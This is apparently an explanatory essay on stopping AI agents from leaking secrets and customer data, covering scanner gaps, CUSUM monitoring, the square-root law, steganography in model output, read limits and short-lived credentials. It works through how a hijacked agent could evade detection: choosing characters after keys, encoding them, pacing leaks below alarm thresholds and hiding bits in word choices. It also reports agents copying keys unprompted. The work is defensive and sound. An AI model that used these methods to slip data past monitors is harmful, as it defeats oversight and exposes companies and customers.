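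Scanners miss some secrets because of small errors in their patterns. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) wrote a scanner, generated keys that matched its rules, and placed them in different surroundings. The scanner found at least 99.7% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen, because some of its rules required a key to end in a letter or digit. One common type of key would end in a hyphen by chance only once in 64 times. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, recognises many keys only if a character from a fixed list follows them. This flaw affects six of the nine types of key it detected.

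An employee who pastes a key into the wrong file will rarely run into these gaps. But a hijacked agent can choose which character follows the key, write the key backwards, or split it across two messages.

A company can avoid most false alarms by searching for the exact values of its own keys. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MCPHunt* to study agents that had no reason to hide anything. They planted fake keys in the files, databases and web pages that the agents used, and searched the agents' tool calls for those keys. They then had another AI model read 150 of the runs in which the agent had read a key but the search had found nothing. The model flagged 12 runs, of which four contained fragments of a key and eight only mentioned the kind of secret or its location.

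Exact matching missed little when agents copied keys openly, but it can't find a key that an agent has encoded, and it needs a complete list of what to look for. When Li and colleagues used a similar method to block one model's tool calls, keys still got through in 18 of 387 runs. All 18 involved a web browser, and the software was not tracking keys that arrived in downloaded web pages.

### Two thousand pages in a year

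A theft at Google shows that a damaging leak can involve little data. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, took confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment, which alleges that Ding got past Google's data loss prevention (DLP) by copying text from source files into the Notes application on a company laptop. Ding then allegedly converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

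Trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August a judge threw out the espionage convictions but found that the evidence supported the trade-secret verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

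As plain text, 2,000 pages are about 6 megabytes. PDF files can be much larger, but even at ten times that size, everything Ding stole would have fitted within a single day's limit of 100 megabytes. He took about a year, or about six pages a day. An AI agent that can read documents and write new ones could reformat text in the same way, much faster.

### A running sum for slow leaks

A low-and-slow leak looks ordinary on any single day, so the company has to add up evidence over many days. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day, the company updates a score:

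Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the amount of data that left on day t, μ is the normal daily mean, and k is the slack, an allowance for small variations. If the score would fall below zero, it is set to zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the company normally sends out exactly 40 megabytes every day, and sets the slack at 10 megabytes and the alarm at 100. These are the results for thieves who work at different speeds.

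| Extra data per day | Daily change in the score | Alarm goes off | Data stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 megabytes | +20 | Day 5 | 150 megabytes |
| 15 megabytes | +5 | Day 20 | 300 megabytes |
| 11 megabytes | +1 | Day 100 | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 5 megabytes | None, stays at 0 | Never | 1.8 gigabytes a year |

None of these thieves exceeds the daily limit of 100 megabytes. CUSUM catches the fastest one in five days, but by then it has taken three times as much data as the customer file contains, and the slower ones take more.

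The thief can also steal the customer file quickly. Sending all 50 megabytes in one day raises the score by only 40, and the score returns to zero after four normal days. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), CUSUM is mainly designed for changes that persist, so an attacker can delay detection by working on and off.

Irregular timing can't raise a thief's long-run average above the slack, though. To keep the score below h for n days, the thief must steal less than h + kn in total, or 100 + 10n megabytes in this example. A token bucket that holds 100 megabytes and refills at 10 a day sets the same bound, except that CUSUM raises an alarm instead of refusing the transfer. At 10 megabytes a day, stealing the terabyte of weights would take about 270 years, ten times as long as under the daily limit alone.

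Real traffic varies randomly, which can also set off the alarm. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), common settings are a slack of half a standard deviation and an alarm at four standard deviations. If daily traffic has a standard deviation of 20 megabytes, the slack is 10 megabytes and the alarm is at 80. Assuming traffic follows a bell curve and each day is independent, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 11 months. Raising the alarm to 100 megabytes reduces this to one every two and a half years, but catches the leak of 30 megabytes a day about one day later.

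Random variation also means the leak of 5 megabytes a day would set off the alarm at 100, after about 140 days on average. By then the thief would have about 700 megabytes, and an investigator might see only a few busy days.

Reducing the slack would let the company detect smaller leaks, but it would also cause more false alarms. Engineers who want to detect the gradual diversion of nuclear material have a similar problem. As *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) explains, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any method if the operator knows what the data looks like both normally and during a theft. A company can measure its normal activity, provided nobody was stealing data at the time, but the thief decides what the theft looks like.

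### How much can hide in normal variation

Even a perfect detector would miss some leaks. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a sender who hides a weak radio signal in background noise while a warden listens for it. The paper proves that over n uses of the channel, the amount of information the sender can both hide and deliver reliably grows only with √n, a result known as the square root law. A sender who tries to send more will eventually either get caught or send a signal too weak for the receiver to read.

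The proof uses the fact that the warden learns an amount from each observation roughly proportional to the square of the signal's power. If the warden gets 100 times as many observations, each must reveal a hundredth as much for the sender to stay hidden, so the sender must cut the power to a tenth. A hundred times as many transmissions at a tenth of the power carry ten times as much information. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extended the law to many channels that carry separate symbols instead of a continuous signal.

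Similarly, if the company's daily traffic varies by 20 megabytes, its total over n days varies by 20√n megabytes. Suppose a thief spreads the leak evenly and keeps its total to a quarter of that, or 5√n megabytes. Someone who knows the normal mean and variation exactly, and uses the best possible test, would then judge correctly whether there was a leak only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

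| Time | Data the thief can hide |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 megabytes |
| 100 days | 50 megabytes |
| 1 year | 96 megabytes |
| 27 years | 500 megabytes |
| 110 million years | 1 terabyte |

The square root law would therefore protect the weights almost completely, but the customer file could leak in 100 days and the key on the first day.

The square-root law's conditions rarely hold for AI agents. The version in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) requires that the warden be able to subtract all the predictable traffic and know exactly how much the remainder normally varies. It also requires that the sender not hide anything in traffic that the sender controls and the warden can't predict. If the warden's uncertainty never shrinks, the amount the sender can hide may grow in proportion to the traffic rather than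 to its square root.

A company doesn't know its agents' normal traffic that precisely, because the traffic changes whenever it gains customers, launches a product or updates the model. If it can't tell whether the true mean is 40 megabytes a day or 45, a thief can take 5 megabytes every day unnoticed. That adds up to 1.8 gigabytes in a year, about 19 times the limit under the square root law.

According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, the amount of data that can be hidden grows in proportion to the amount of ordinary material if hiding it leaves the material's statistics completely unchanged. The paper describes this as unlikely for material such as photographs, because nobody knows their statistics perfectly. But agents write their own traffic, and a language model calculates the probability of every word it might write. An attacker who controls the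 server can use those probabilities to choose words that carry hidden data and still look like the model's normal output.

Replaying the model's answers makes leaking a secret harder, but 0.03 bits per token still escaped the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. At that rate, a thief could send a 256-bit key in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

### Limits on what an agent can read

A read limit caps the number of records that a database returns to an agent, and the agent can't leak a record it has never read. Disguising data on its way out doesn't evade the limit, because the database counts the records before the agent can compress, encode or rephrase them.

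The shop's agent handles 400 conversations a day and normally needs one customer record for each. If the shop limits it to 600 records a day, reading all 100,000 would take 167 days. Under the shop's upload limit of 1 megabyte a day, sending them all as plain text would take 200 days. Compressing the records to a fifth of their size would cut the sending time to 40 days, but it would not change how long the agent takes to read them.

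The choice of what to count in a database matters as much as the size of the limit. In 2025, a former engineer at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, copied personal data from the accounts of about 33.7 million customers. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the engineer ran tests first and then used web-crawling tools. According to Reuters' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026), the breach lasted from April to November, and the engineer's program made around 140 million queries. That averages more than 600,000 queries a day, but only about four per customer account over the whole breach.

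The engineer used a stolen key to forge a login for each account, so a read limit on each account would probably not have stopped the queries. A customer checking a delivery could easily make four. A limit on total reads by each program or network address might have worked, unless the engineer had spread the queries over many addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined Coupang a record $409 million, about two-thirds of it for the leak (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*).

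The main drawback of a read limit is that it blocks legitimate work on many records at once. If the shop wants its agent to find every customer who bought a faulty kettle, the agent might need to read 5,000 records. A person could approve that job separately, or the database could return only a total when the agent doesn't need names.

Under this limit, a patient thief also has 200 unused reads a day, enough to pick out the most valuable customers. The shop could prevent most of this theft by letting the agent open a record only while that customer has an open conversation. The agent would then have to ask a person before looking at any other account, for example to check whether two accounts belong to the same fraudster.

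A read limit can't protect a key, because an agent needs to read it only once.

### Credentials that expire

Replacing keys often ensures that a leaked key soon stops working. The engineer left Coupang in November 2024, according to Reuters, but Coupang did not promptly cancel the stolen key. The engineer first tried to get in the following January and succeeded in April. If Coupang had replaced its key every 30 days, the stolen one would have stopped working before the first attempt.

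An agent's credentials can have a much shorter lifetime. Suppose a thief steals the password to the shop's payment system and issues one $200 refund a second, bypassing the enforcement point. If the password expires after 15 minutes, the thief can take at most $180,000.

Giving a secret a short lifetime can also protect it from a slow leak, as in the National Computer Security Center's example of eight-hour keys. If the shop's agent can signal only through its choice of depot, it can send at most 120 bits in the first hour, so a 256-bit key that lasts an hour would expire before the agent could leak half of it. A short lifetime doesn't help if the agent can write free text.

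Short-lived credentials make the company depend on the system that issues new ones. If credentials last 15 minutes and that system fails for an hour, every agent stops working. A long task can also fail partway through if the agent can't renew its access. The issuing system needs a permanent secret, which becomes a more valuable target than any of the credentials the system replaces. An attacker who still controls the agent can steal the next credential too.

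The shop can't make most customer data expire. It can change its payment password in a minute, but a customer's leaked address stays accurate until the customer moves.

### Secrets the agent never sees

The most reliable way to stop an agent from leaking a key is to never give it the key. Agents copy keys even when nobody is attacking them. Li and colleagues gave five models ordinary office tasks, such as writing a report about a project whose files contained fake keys. When a task didn't require copying any keys, the agents still copied at least one in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model.

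Telling GPT-5.4 in detail which data it must not copy, and why, reduced its rate from 13.9% to 0.3% without lowering the share of tasks it completed. But the effect varied between models, and an attacker who has taken over an agent can tell it to ignore such instructions.

If the shop keeps its payment password in a separate tool, as in Narasimha's design, the agent has no password to leak, whether in one message or over several months.

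The same approach works for some customer data. The agent could write "send the replacement to customer 7731", and other software could fill in the address. But then the agent couldn't notice a missing house number or tell a customer where the parcel was going. The shop could let the agent see the address only when a customer raises a problem with a delivery.

Someone also has to build and maintain a tool for each thing the agent needs to do. A coding agent that can't see a password may be unable to work out why a login fails, and its users will be tempted to paste the password into the chat. The tool carries out any request it accepts as valid, so a hijacked agent can still use it to issue false refunds, up to the shop's limits.
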